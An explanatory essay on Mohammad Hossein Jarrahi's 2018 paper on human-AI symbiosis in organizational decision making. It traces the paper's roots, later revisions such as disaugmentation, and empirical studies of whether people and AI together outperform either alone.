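# Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi's 2018 paper on human-AI symbiosis in organizational decision making

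## What the 2018 paper argues

Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, studies how artificial intelligence changes work. He takes a sociotechnical approach, which means he studies a technology together with the organization that adopts it. LaFaro (2024) reports in *An Unexpected Colleague* that he tells his students to think of themselves as a surgeon who must understand both an artificial heart and the body that will receive it.

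In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, published in the management journal *Business Horizons*, Jarrahi (2018) proposed that people and AI systems should share organizational decisions. AI would extend human thinking when a decision involves more information than a person can process, while people would bring intuition when information is missing or those involved interpret the situation differently. Each side would contribute what it does better and strengthen the other, an arrangement he called human-AI symbiosis.

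Jarrahi wrote the 2018 paper in response to a growing fear that smart machines would soon replace many human decision makers. He collected some of the forecasts behind that fear in an article he wrote soon afterwards, *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence*. Manyika and colleagues had estimated in 2017 that half of today's work activities could be automated by 2055, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AI to match people at cognitive tasks in 2029. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had already written in 1960 that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be able to perform any human function in an organization. In the 2018 paper, Jarrahi asked the narrower question of which parts of decision making suit a machine and which suit a person.

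This account of his answer is based on the article's published abstract, his later restatements, and the university's profile of him, which quotes the article.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

The word symbiosis goes back to the psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, whom LaFaro names as Jarrahi's inspiration. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, began with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the two thrive together. Licklider wanted a similar bond between a person and a computer, and he distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends the operator's arm or eye. In the other, engineers automate whatever they can, and the remaining people do the jobs that could not feasibly be automated.

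Licklider admitted that his evidence was slight. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. One comparison took several hours of calculation before he could make it by eye in a few seconds. He therefore proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations and fill in where the computer had no applicable routine. This duty is the closest precedent for Jarrahi's claim that people should lead under uncertainty.

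Licklider did not expect this division of labor to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions. He defended symbiosis as the best use of the long interim, which he put at 15 years, though it "may be 10 or 500." The division has since changed. Licklider gave computers a clearly secondary role in diagnosis and pattern matching, whereas Jarrahi, in *Designing for human-AI symbiosis* (2026), lists pattern recognition among the strengths of AI.

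Jarrahi's abstract links his premise to intelligence augmentation, the aim of designing machines to extend human abilities rather than replace people. Deloitte's *Cognitive collaboration*, an essay from the same period, contrasts this with the older ambition of building machines that think as people do. Its example is insurance underwriting, which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had ranked among the five jobs most open to computerization. According to the essay, algorithms can handle standard car and home policies, and often small, simple business risks, leaving underwriters more time for unusual businesses with little past data. The essay recommends that people and algorithms work together on complex, new or ambiguous cases. Jarrahi examines decisions of that kind and asks which part people should lead and which part machines should lead.

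### Analysis, intuition and two ways of not knowing

The paper's argument relies mostly on two distinctions from management research. The first is between analytical and intuitive decision making. Analytical decision making means deliberately gathering information and reasoning through it, as when a manager scores five suppliers on price, quality and delivery. Intuitive decision making means reaching a quick, holistic judgment that draws on experience and is hard to put into words, as when a manager leaves a meeting sure that a supplier will let the firm down but cannot quite say why.

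Researchers disagree about how different intuition is from analysis. Simon held that intuition is analysis that long practice has turned into habit, so an expert recognizes a situation that a beginner has to work out. Others treat intuition as a separate kind of thinking that takes in a situation as a whole. The dispute matters for dividing work between people and machines, because if intuition is mostly recognition built up from past cases, a system that learns from enough cases might acquire much of it. In summarizing Jarrahi's paper, LaFaro comes closer to the view that intuition is separate, connecting intuitive decisions with imagination, creativity and gut instinct, and calling these intrinsically human.

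The second distinction concerns what a decision maker lacks. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, asked why organizations process information and gave two answers. One is to reduce uncertainty, which they define as the absence of information. They compare this to the game of twenty questions, in which the player knows what to ask, every answer narrows the field, and the uncertainty disappears once the player has identified the object. A firm that wants to know how customers will react to a new label also knows what to ask, and may find the answer through a study.

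The other answer is to reduce equivocality, which means that a situation has several conflicting interpretations. Managers do not agree on what the question is, and more data may not help or may make things worse. Daft and Lengel give the case of engineering, marketing and production managers who disagree about which goals the company should emphasize. Outside data will not resolve the disagreement, so the managers have to create an answer by talking until they reach a shared view. A manager facing equivocality does not know which variables belong in the problem, whereas uncertainty means not knowing a variable's value. The two often occur together, as when a firm launches a new product.

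Jarrahi uses both conditions and adds complexity, a situation with more variables and data than a person can process. Complexity is in a sense the reverse of uncertainty, because the information exists but there is too much of it.

### The argument step by step

Jarrahi starts from the idea that people make workplace decisions analytically or intuitively. He argues that AI systems are stronger at analysis, because they can process more information, and that people are stronger at intuition. Organizational decisions typically involve uncertainty, complexity and equivocality, which call for different strengths. He concludes that each side should lead where its strength fits, with the other in support.

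AI leads when decisions are complex, because a system can work through far more data than any manager. According to LaFaro's summary, AI will always be able to handle more of this work than people can. People still choose where to look and what data to collect. A retailer's software may find patterns in millions of sales records, but someone decided to search sales records rather than complaints or staff turnover.

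People take the lead when a decision involves uncertainty. LaFaro illustrates this with a company choosing between two investors. A start-up can offer little money at first but would leave the company freer to pursue new ideas. An established corporation would pay more but has specific requirements for the next three years. An AI system can use data on both investors to weigh the advantages and drawbacks and pick the option that looks most logical on paper. The owners will try to get to know the people they would be working with and consider how those relationships would affect their goals. LaFaro concludes that using both methods together leads to a better outcome than using either alone.

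The example illustrates Jarrahi's claim but does not test it. It also shows that "intuition" covers more than one advantage. The owners can have dinner with the investors and learn things that a system given only financial records cannot. They also know what they themselves want, such as how much money they would give up for independence. Only their feel for whether the relationship will work is intuition in the strict sense. A machine could narrow the gap in information if it were given better data, but knowing what the owners want has little to do with how well anyone predicts.

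The case also fits the older definitions poorly. For Daft and Lengel, uncertainty is resolved by acquiring data and analyzing it systematically, which sounds like work for a machine. Their example of a firm deciding whether to acquire another company closely resembles an investor's choice, but they classify it as equivocality because data cannot establish for certain whether the two companies would fit. Jarrahi uses "uncertainty" more broadly. In a later article with two medical co-authors, he defines it as missing information about "the big picture and alternative decision routes." On that reading, humans have the advantage when a further search of the records would not supply the missing information, and his premises imply that AI should do the work when it would.

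The case for people is clearest under equivocality. When several parties cannot agree on a plan, people can negotiate, build consensus and rally support, while AI can analyze the parties' sentiments and offer diverse interpretations of the situation. The investor decision would become equivocal if one founder saw the corporation's money as a rescue and another saw it as a takeover. An AI system could present both interpretations, and perhaps a third that neither founder had considered. The founders would still have to agree on one and run the company together.

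### One decision, two contributors

Jarrahi argues for dividing the work within a decision between people and AI, rather than giving complex decisions to computers and uncertain ones to managers. Most serious decisions involve more than one of the conditions he describes, such as complexity and uncertainty, and both people and AI have a part in handling each condition. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a profile by Jarrahi's own school, UNC SILS, describes the practical counterpart, in which an organization maps its work processes and determines which tasks people do best and which AI systems do best.

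*The key to an effective AI-powered digital pathology* (Jarrahi, Davoudi and Haeri, 2022) gives the most detailed example of the 2018 thesis that people are suited to uncertainty and AI to complexity. It applies the thesis to grading meningioma, the most common primary brain tumor. Pathologists first set the criteria for a grade 2 tumor, such as brain invasion or a certain density of dividing cells. The AI system searches the tissue images for those features, which could take a person hours, and may find associations that no pathologist had noticed. The pathologist confirms or rejects the findings, and the system improves from the corrections. The pathologist then considers the findings alongside the patient's history and prognosis, makes the diagnosis and recommends what to do next.

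The doctor and the AI pass work back and forth within one diagnosis, and neither could hand all of it to the other. Jarrahi and colleagues contrast this with "end-to-end" systems that give the doctor a finished diagnosis, which is faster but leaves the doctor little to reason with. Their article describes a way of working and does not measure whether the joint diagnoses are more accurate. It also leaves out equivocality, the condition the 2018 paper relies on most.

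On this reading, evidence that AI helps with uncertain decisions does not count against Jarrahi's thesis, since he expects AI to help with them. Evidence against the thesis would show that an organization can decide just as well without a person handling the uncertain or equivocal part of a decision.

### A description, a prediction and a recommendation

The argument mixes three claims that need different kinds of support. One is the descriptive claim that AI processes more information than people and works analytically. Jarrahi's article on the "smart artificial intelligence" describes AI in the late 2010s, when most systems worked only in narrow domains, transferred poorly from one task to another and needed large numbers of training examples. Later systems can make a claim of this kind false even if it was true when it was made.

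In a sentence LaFaro quotes from the 2018 paper, Jarrahi writes that the role of people and their intuition in uncertain and "especially" equivocal decisions "remains unquestionable." Jarrahi is responding to a fear about the future, so the sentence works as a prediction even though it is in the present tense. It goes further than Licklider, who was ready to concede the distant future to machines. The word "especially" suggests that Jarrahi held the claim about equivocality more firmly than the one about uncertainty.

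The description alone does not support so strong a prediction, since narrow systems may become broader. Jarrahi gives further reasons in the follow-up article. He argues that judgment requires an understanding of context, common sense, and the ability to act in situations without precedent. Much of the logic of skilled work is also hard to write down, and he thought algorithms were unlikely to match people at it however smart they became. Yet he also reports there that learning algorithms can already pick up aspects of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully explain. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because if a machine can learn from examples what nobody can explain, the difficulty of explaining it is a much weaker reason to expect people to keep their advantage.

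Finally, Jarrahi recommends that designers build AI to augment human contributions, not replace them. The prediction supports this recommendation, because if people remain indispensable to part of a decision, a design that removes them will lead to worse decisions. But the recommendation doesn't depend entirely on the prediction. Jarrahi also argues that human participation keeps someone accountable for the decision and keeps workers from losing their skills. The company owners might want to choose their own investor even if a machine could choose better, since they would have to live with the choice.

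## How management scholars and Jarrahi himself have revised the idea

### How later researchers have used the paper

LaFaro reports that *Business Horizons* named the paper its best article of 2018. A second article on symbiosis, by Jarrahi and three co-authors, won the same award for 2023, according to UNC SILS. It explores how AI could help organizations create, store, retrieve and share knowledge, according to RealKM's *How artificial intelligence can support knowledge management in organizations* (2023).

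EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed 155 citations of Jarrahi's 2018 paper in August 2025, counting only works in its own index. The biography printed with Jarrahi's 2026 essay reports "more than 4,000 citations," but that figure covers all his research on human-AI symbiosis. Neither count separates citations that agree with him from those that don't.

Some researchers cite only half of Jarrahi's argument. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, credit him with the observation that machine-learning models draw on far more data than people could efficiently process, but cite other authors on human strengths such as common sense. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, cite both halves, that AI can support people in complex tasks and that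 greater uncertainty is a reason to keep a person involved.

Irons and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, wanted to help organizations choose between automating a task, giving a person AI advice, and having the person and the AI solve a problem through repeated exchanges. Their criteria include uncertainty and complexity, but also the stakes of the decision and the workers' need to keep their skills. They also cite research suggesting that people find it harder to notice and correct an AI system's errors as tasks become more complex. This is awkward for Jarrahi's scheme, because managers may have the most trouble checking the AI's analysis in the complex cases where they most need that analysis.

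Rastogi and colleagues break the broad contrast between analysis and intuition into more specific differences. A doctor and a model may have different information, since the doctor can see how ill a patient looks and the model may have only the records. People and models may also have different goals. A banker may want to keep a long-standing client, while a model only estimates the risk of default. The company owners choosing between two investors had both information and goals that the machine lacked. Rastogi and colleagues treat the joint decision as a weighted average of the human's decision and the model's, and use simulations to find the best weights when information or goals differ.

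### How augmentation can lead to automation

Jarrahi's advice to augment people rather than replace them was common at the time. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, reviewed three popular business books that gave managers much the same advice, and objected that managers cannot neatly separate augmentation from automation. They define automation as a machine taking over a task, and augmentation as a person working closely with a machine on it. An organization can choose one or the other for a single task at a single moment, but over time, or across connected tasks, each tends to lead to the other.

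Their main example is the fragrance company Symrise. An AI system searched the company's database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. Master perfumers confirmed or rejected these links and added their own. After two years, the company considered the model reliable enough to generate ideas for fragrances automatically. But automating this step created new joint work before and after it. The perfumers now enter the customer's requirements, choose one of the formulas the system proposes, and refine it with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

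JP Morgan Chase followed a similar path in hiring. Its personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated assessing candidates, though managers still make the final selection. Raisch and Krakowski expect such a system to work less well as jobs change. If bankers come to need advanced data science, for example, records of past employees will not show who is good at it, and managers will have to work with the AI system again to find new predictors.

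These cases make Jarrahi's division of labor look less stable. In his later example of brain-tumor diagnosis, the pathologist's corrections improve the AI system. At Symrise, similar corrections helped build a system that took over part of the experts' work. Human involvement in a task can therefore be a step toward automating it.

Raisch and Krakowski expect managers to remain part of the process. They argue that machines have no purposes of their own, so people must set the objectives and take responsibility for the results. They also point out that no codified data exist on matters such as whether a candidate will fit a firm's culture. Another of their reasons, that a machine can do only the task it was trained for, no longer holds for general-purpose language models.

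Raisch and Krakowski warn against committing wholly to either automation or augmentation. A company that only automates gradually loses the people who know how to change its processes. A company that only augments has to pay for constant human involvement, keeps human biases in its decisions, and may respond to failed projects by investing even more in them. They recommend moving between the two while people keep responsibility for the process as a whole. Their argument is theoretical, and they took the company cases from other writers' accounts. The cases show that companies do move between the two, but not that this leads to better decisions.

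### Combining answers to the same question

Jarrahi's scheme assumes that people and AI gain by specializing. Phanish Puranam, who studies how organizations divide work, has pointed out that a person and an algorithm can instead make the same decision separately and then combine their answers. Irons and colleagues cite Puranam and several co-authors for the hypothesis that this can improve accuracy when people and AI make different kinds of errors.

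Suppose an analyst and an algorithm each estimate the value of a share worth $100. If the analyst's estimate is $110 and the algorithm's is $92, the average is $101, which is closer than either estimate. If the algorithm's estimate is $108 instead, the average is $109, and the company would have done better to use the algorithm alone.

In general, how much averaging two estimates helps depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If both estimates are correct on average and their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it at all when they are identical (ρ = 1).

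For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hire someone, voting can have a similar effect. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. One person and one algorithm can tie, so they would need a third judge or a tie-breaking rule.

For this to work, it is enough that the person and the machine are similarly accurate and tend to be wrong in different cases, so the person need not be intuitive or the machine analytical. People could therefore be worth including even where they have no special strength. But they would be easier to replace than in Jarrahi's account, because a second algorithm with different errors might do just as well.

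Combining answers also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If a company records only whether the joint recommendation succeeded, the analyst cannot tell whether a failure came from the human estimate or the algorithm's. To find out, the company would have to keep both original estimates and compare each with the outcome.

### AI advice in three radiology departments

An AI system's advice can improve a person's decision only if the person considers it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied whether doctors did so at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments. They documented over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third estimated the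 bone age of children whose growth or puberty seemed delayed.

In all three departments, the radiologists made their own judgment before looking at an AI tool's result. The results came without explanations and differed from the radiologists' judgments in most cases. These disagreements made the radiologists less certain. One breast specialist could not see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical.

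Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI results in their final diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring images, changed the contrast and checked older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks this way, accepted two and rejected the other. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices" and the outcome "engaged augmentation." The checks took extra time, but the radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses afterward, even when they overruled the tool.

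The breast specialists each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on a case. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. The bone-age specialists had only a single X-ray and a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals, so they could not check a result as precise as 11 years and 8 months. Software that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind a result was available for this tool, but the hospital had not installed it.

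The study complicates Jarrahi's idea that AI can support people deciding under uncertainty. The AI's advice created uncertainty, even about bone age, which the radiologists had considered fairly straightforward. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to investigate a result when they have enough time and detailed images, and when they think the tool might detect something they would miss. The three departments differed in all of these ways, so the study cannot establish which mattered most.

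The study also cannot show which department used AI best, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore their tool. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that keeping a person in the loop without this kind of engagement amounts to automation. That fairly describes a doctor who accepts every result unexamined, but one who ignores every result is closer to working alone.

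### Jarrahi's revisions from 2019 to 2025

Jarrahi had already written about opaque AI in his 2019 article on the "smart artificial intelligence." In it, he borrowed a distinction from Shoshana Zuboff, who had studied the computerization of workplaces in the 1980s. A computer automates work when it performs a task faster or more efficiently, and "informates" work when it also produces information that helps people understand what they and their organization are doing.

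One of his examples is marketing software that analyzes job changes, news articles and government filings for signs that a company might become a customer. Salespeople could study these signs to learn more about their market, or they could just call the companies the software recommends. Jarrahi called the second habit cognitive complacency and worried that it could lead workers to lose their skills. He proposed an interface that would explain the system's inferences to users while the system learned what information they needed. In 2018 he had asked what people and AI are each good at, and a year later he was also asking how working with AI changes the people who use it.

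Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands developed the idea of mutual improvement in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Hybrid Intelligence Based on Mutual Augmentation* (2022). People can improve AI, for instance by correcting it, and AI can improve human thinking. The three authors call the result hybrid intelligence. They also discuss tacit knowledge in both people and machines.

Jarrahi then gave more attention to rivalry. In a 2023 Harvard Business Review article, *What Will Working With AI Really Require?*, Jarrahi, Monahan and Leonardi compared people and AI to members of a track team, who race against each other in the sprint and work together in the relay. Workers therefore need some skills that give them an advantage over AI and others that help them work with it. By 2024 he was calling the relationship "coopetition," a mixture of cooperation and competition, and he told LaFaro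 that people should remember AI "is not our friend." This relationship is less harmonious than the one suggested by Licklider's example of biological symbiosis, the fig tree and its insect.

In the talk *Shaping the Future of Work*, Jarrahi (2025) urged researchers to move beyond the choice between automation and augmentation, study how people and AI affect each other, and take AI's agency into account. The same year, he and Ritala published an article that looks at AI agents, systems that can act with some independence, as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term when one party delegates work to another whose aims may differ and whose actions are hard to observe, as when shareholders rely on a manager. If AI agents are like the manager, an organization has to decide how much to delegate to them and how to supervise them, as well as which tasks they do best.

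### Disaugmentation and the 2026 essay

Jarrahi brought many of these ideas together in *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, which the technology company Kyndryl published in June 2026. He now defines symbiosis as an arrangement in which people and AI develop complementary abilities over time, and he asks leaders to make three changes.

The first is to use AI to build workers' abilities as well as to save time. Jarrahi suggests that people keep leading some tasks so that they develop the judgment they will need in five years. On other tasks, people and AI could work on the same problem in parallel and learn from comparing their answers, as in a Swedish breast-screening trial he cites. This resembles the arrangement Puranam describes, although Jarrahi values the disagreements for what people can learn from them.

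Jarrahi next proposes replacing simple oversight with an arrangement in which people and AI learn from each other. Having a person approve AI results helps with accountability, but Jarrahi thinks it gives people too narrow a role. He wants them to also correct the system and supply context it lacks. They should learn when to trust it, so that they neither defer to it automatically nor abandon it after one mistake.

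Finally, he wants companies to plan for AI across the whole organization, as a portfolio of interacting agents and people. One department's new system can make work worse in another, and the harm often falls on the people with the least power. A company can miss both effects if it judges each project only by how much money that project saves.

Jarrahi most wants leaders to avoid disaugmentation, his name for the slow loss of judgment, expertise and discretion when an organization adds AI without redesigning the work around it. Junior consultants may learn to polish AI-written text without learning to build an argument. Customer-service workers may follow the suggested replies and never learn to handle a difficult case. At first this can look like progress, because output becomes faster and cheaper. The organization may discover the problem only when the system fails and too few people know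 what to do.

Raisch and Krakowski had described a similar loss of skill in companies that automate too much. Jarrahi also blames treating AI "purely as automation," but the workers in his examples still have their jobs and handle the output, so their work is nominally augmented. This suggests that Jarrahi's 2018 advice to augment people is not enough to protect their skills. The examples are only illustrations, though, and Jarrahi does not measure how common disaugmentation is or how quickly it happens. Researchers could measure disaugmentation by comparing how well workers handle difficult cases without AI before and after a company introduces it.

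Jarrahi has kept the list of strengths. The essay credits people with contextual judgment, ethical reasoning and tacit knowledge, and AI with speed, scale and consistency. But the human strengths no longer look permanent, since people can lose them through lack of practice. An organization that wants to rely on human judgment has to give people work that develops it.

A company might let junior staff assess difficult cases, even where AI would do better, so that it has experienced staff later. Until then, it would have to accept some worse decisions or pay someone to check them, and the essay does not explain how to decide when this is worthwhile.

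## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

A company can judge an AI tool by checking whether people who use it do better than people who work without it. A stricter test also measures how well the AI does alone. The combination achieves synergy only if it beats both people alone and the AI alone.

The two tests can give opposite results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent when they could see an AI system's predictions. But the system alone was right 73 percent of the time, so the participants would have done better to accept all of its predictions.

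Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it may only matter that people decide better with AI than without it. Jarrahi usually makes the stronger claim of synergy, that people and AI together also decide better than AI alone. Both LaFaro's summary, that the two methods together beat either one, and the medical example Jarrahi offers in support are claims of synergy.

### The lymph-node example

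In LaFaro's 2024 profile, Jarrahi cites a study of lymph-node images in which AI had an error rate of 7.5 percent and pathologists had an error rate of 3.5 percent. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

The figures match those in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). The system it describes won a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It divided each slide into small squares, estimated the probability of tumor in each, and turned the resulting map into one probability for the whole slide. A pathologist independently examined the same test slides.

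The percentages come from the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) and are not shares of misdiagnosed slides. The AUC is the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen cancerous slide a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.925 for the system, 0.966 for the pathologist, and 0.995 for the two combined. Subtracting each from 1 gives the rates in the profile, apart from a small difference in rounding. The system therefore put 7.5 percent of pairs of cancerous and normal slides in the wrong order. How many patients it would misdiagnose depends on the score at which a hospital decides to call a slide cancerous. The percentages are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues themselves call the pathologist's and the combined figures error rates.

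The researchers combined the AI's predictions with the pathologist's after both had finished, so nobody in the study worked with the AI. They do not explain how they combined the predictions. They attribute the improvement to the AI's errors not being strongly correlated with the pathologist's, which is the error cancellation that Puranam describes. A much larger study found the same effect, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. It covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases, and mixed groups of human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone. Both studies are good evidence for pooling separate answers, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a doctor sees the AI's answer and has to decide what to do with it.

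The lymph-node result was also soon out of date. By the time the competition closed in November 2016, the same team had entered an improved system that reached an AUC of 0.994 without a pathologist. Since the AUC cannot exceed 1, a human partner could have added at most 0.006. The pathologist in the example was also unusually thorough and spent about 30 hours on the test slides. Eleven others, who examined them in about two hours to imitate a normal workday, had an average AUC of 0.810.

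### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions or outcomes, so the experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

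People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. They did worse, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, AI helped people, but using only the better of the two would have worked better still. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found signs that studies reporting such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

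The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). For example, in a task of identifying birds in photographs, the AI had the same 73 percent accuracy as in the hotel-review task, but people reached 81 percent on their own and 90 percent with the AI. The two tasks used the same experimental design and pool of participants.

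The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss (−0.27) when people chose among fixed options, as they did in about 85 percent of the comparisons, and a gain (+0.19) when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The loss on choice tasks is a problem for Jarrahi's thesis, which concerns decisions.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*, an almost entirely separate analysis limited to generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those comparisons included a result for AI alone, and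 in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons could therefore have revealed synergy. A company that reads about a successful trial of an AI assistant will usually learn only that people did better with the assistant than without it.

### Settling disagreements

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. If the person keeps any answer the two agree on, they can improve on the AI only when they disagree with it, and only if their judgment in those cases is good enough.

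Suppose a manager and an AI system each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The manager is wrong 20 percent of the time, the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. They will disagree in the other 260, where the system is right 180 times and the manager 80 times. The system alone would get 900 decisions right. To do better than that together, the manager has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements correctly, or over 69 percent.

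Now suppose the system improves until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time. They disagree in 212 cases, and the system is right in 196 of them. The manager must now settle over 92 percent correctly, and there are only 16 cases in which overruling the system would help. In general, if the person's error rate is h and the AI's is a, with h larger than a, the share that the person has to exceed is

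h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

If the two tend to be wrong in the same cases, the requirement is higher still.

The same arithmetic applies to the hotel reviews. Assuming independent errors, participants needed to settle about 69 percent of disagreements correctly to match the AI. Their joint accuracy with the AI was 69 percent, which implies that they settled about 60 percent of disagreements correctly. That is better than chance but worse than always believing the AI.

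If the manager were more accurate than the AI, the threshold would be the same, since the pair would have to beat the manager. But a manager who kept to the original answer would already match it, and would need to accept only a few good corrections to do better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain why combinations succeeded where people were stronger than the AI.

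Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar but more general conclusion. They show that synergy depends on whether the person or the AI can identify and correct the other's errors, and they apply this analysis to seven clinical cases. They also describe a "dominance trap," in which a system's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. So as a system improves, people have fewer errors to catch and may also become less likely to look for them.

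People have the best chance of catching errors when they know something the AI doesn't or can do something it can't. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In one experiment, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while participants could also see a photograph of the house, much as the company owners could meet their potential investors. In another, people and AI classified the same images, and the researchers varied how much their abilities differed. Both kinds of difference helped people and AI together outperform either alone.

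### Learning when to trust the AI

Settling disagreements well may also take practice, which most experiments did not allow. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback.

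Synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback than without it on the same scale, though the range of plausible values just included zero. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.30), but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and is also compatible with no synergy. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation is useful only if people can learn from results whether to believe it.

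None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may differ from the others in other ways. Even so, the finding fits Jarrahi's later advice that people should learn when to rely on a system. That may be difficult in management because feedback can take much longer. A participant classifying birds can see the right answer within seconds, but a company that chooses an investor may wait years for the outcome and will never find out how the other investor would have turned out. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

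### Dividing the work in advance

The best defense of Jarrahi against these averages is that few of the experiments tested what he proposes. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. In Jarrahi's brain-tumor example, the person and the AI each do a different part of the work.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their four comparisons showed an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, nonetheless recommends a division of work much like Jarrahi's. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), he suggests leaving pattern recognition, prediction and data analysis to AI while people spot nuances and apply their understanding of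 the context.

The 2026 analysis gives this idea a little more support. Experiments with some division of labor showed more synergy than those without, and Vaccaro and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 percent of the time. They treat the result as exploratory because they examined many features separately, and because experiments that divide the work may also differ in their tasks or participants. A direct test would give the same decision to a group that divides the work with the AI, a group that chooses between complete answers, and the AI alone.

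Dividing the work produces synergy only if the person is better at one part and the AI at another, and someone knows which is which. Symrise and JP Morgan Chase had to change the division as their systems improved, and a division that works well one year may limit what the AI contributes the next.

Accuracy may also be too narrow a measure. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) would judge a system by whether people keep their skills and whether someone can answer for the decision. They also want designers to consider whether the people affected agree on what a good solution would be. Their framework is conceptual and they do not test it, but it points to a limit of the experiments, which score people and AI on measures the researchers chose. Managers who disagree about the goal have no agreed measure. The experiments also provide little evidence about slow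 effects such as disaugmentation, since most end after a single session.

### Independent readings in Swedish breast screening

The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested radiologists and AI together in routine breast cancer screening. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, followed 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman for further examination.

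Because all three had read every scan, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer first readers.

| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, and recalled slightly fewer women. This is a clear improvement for a hospital that now employs two readers, and it halves the number of first readings radiologists have to do.

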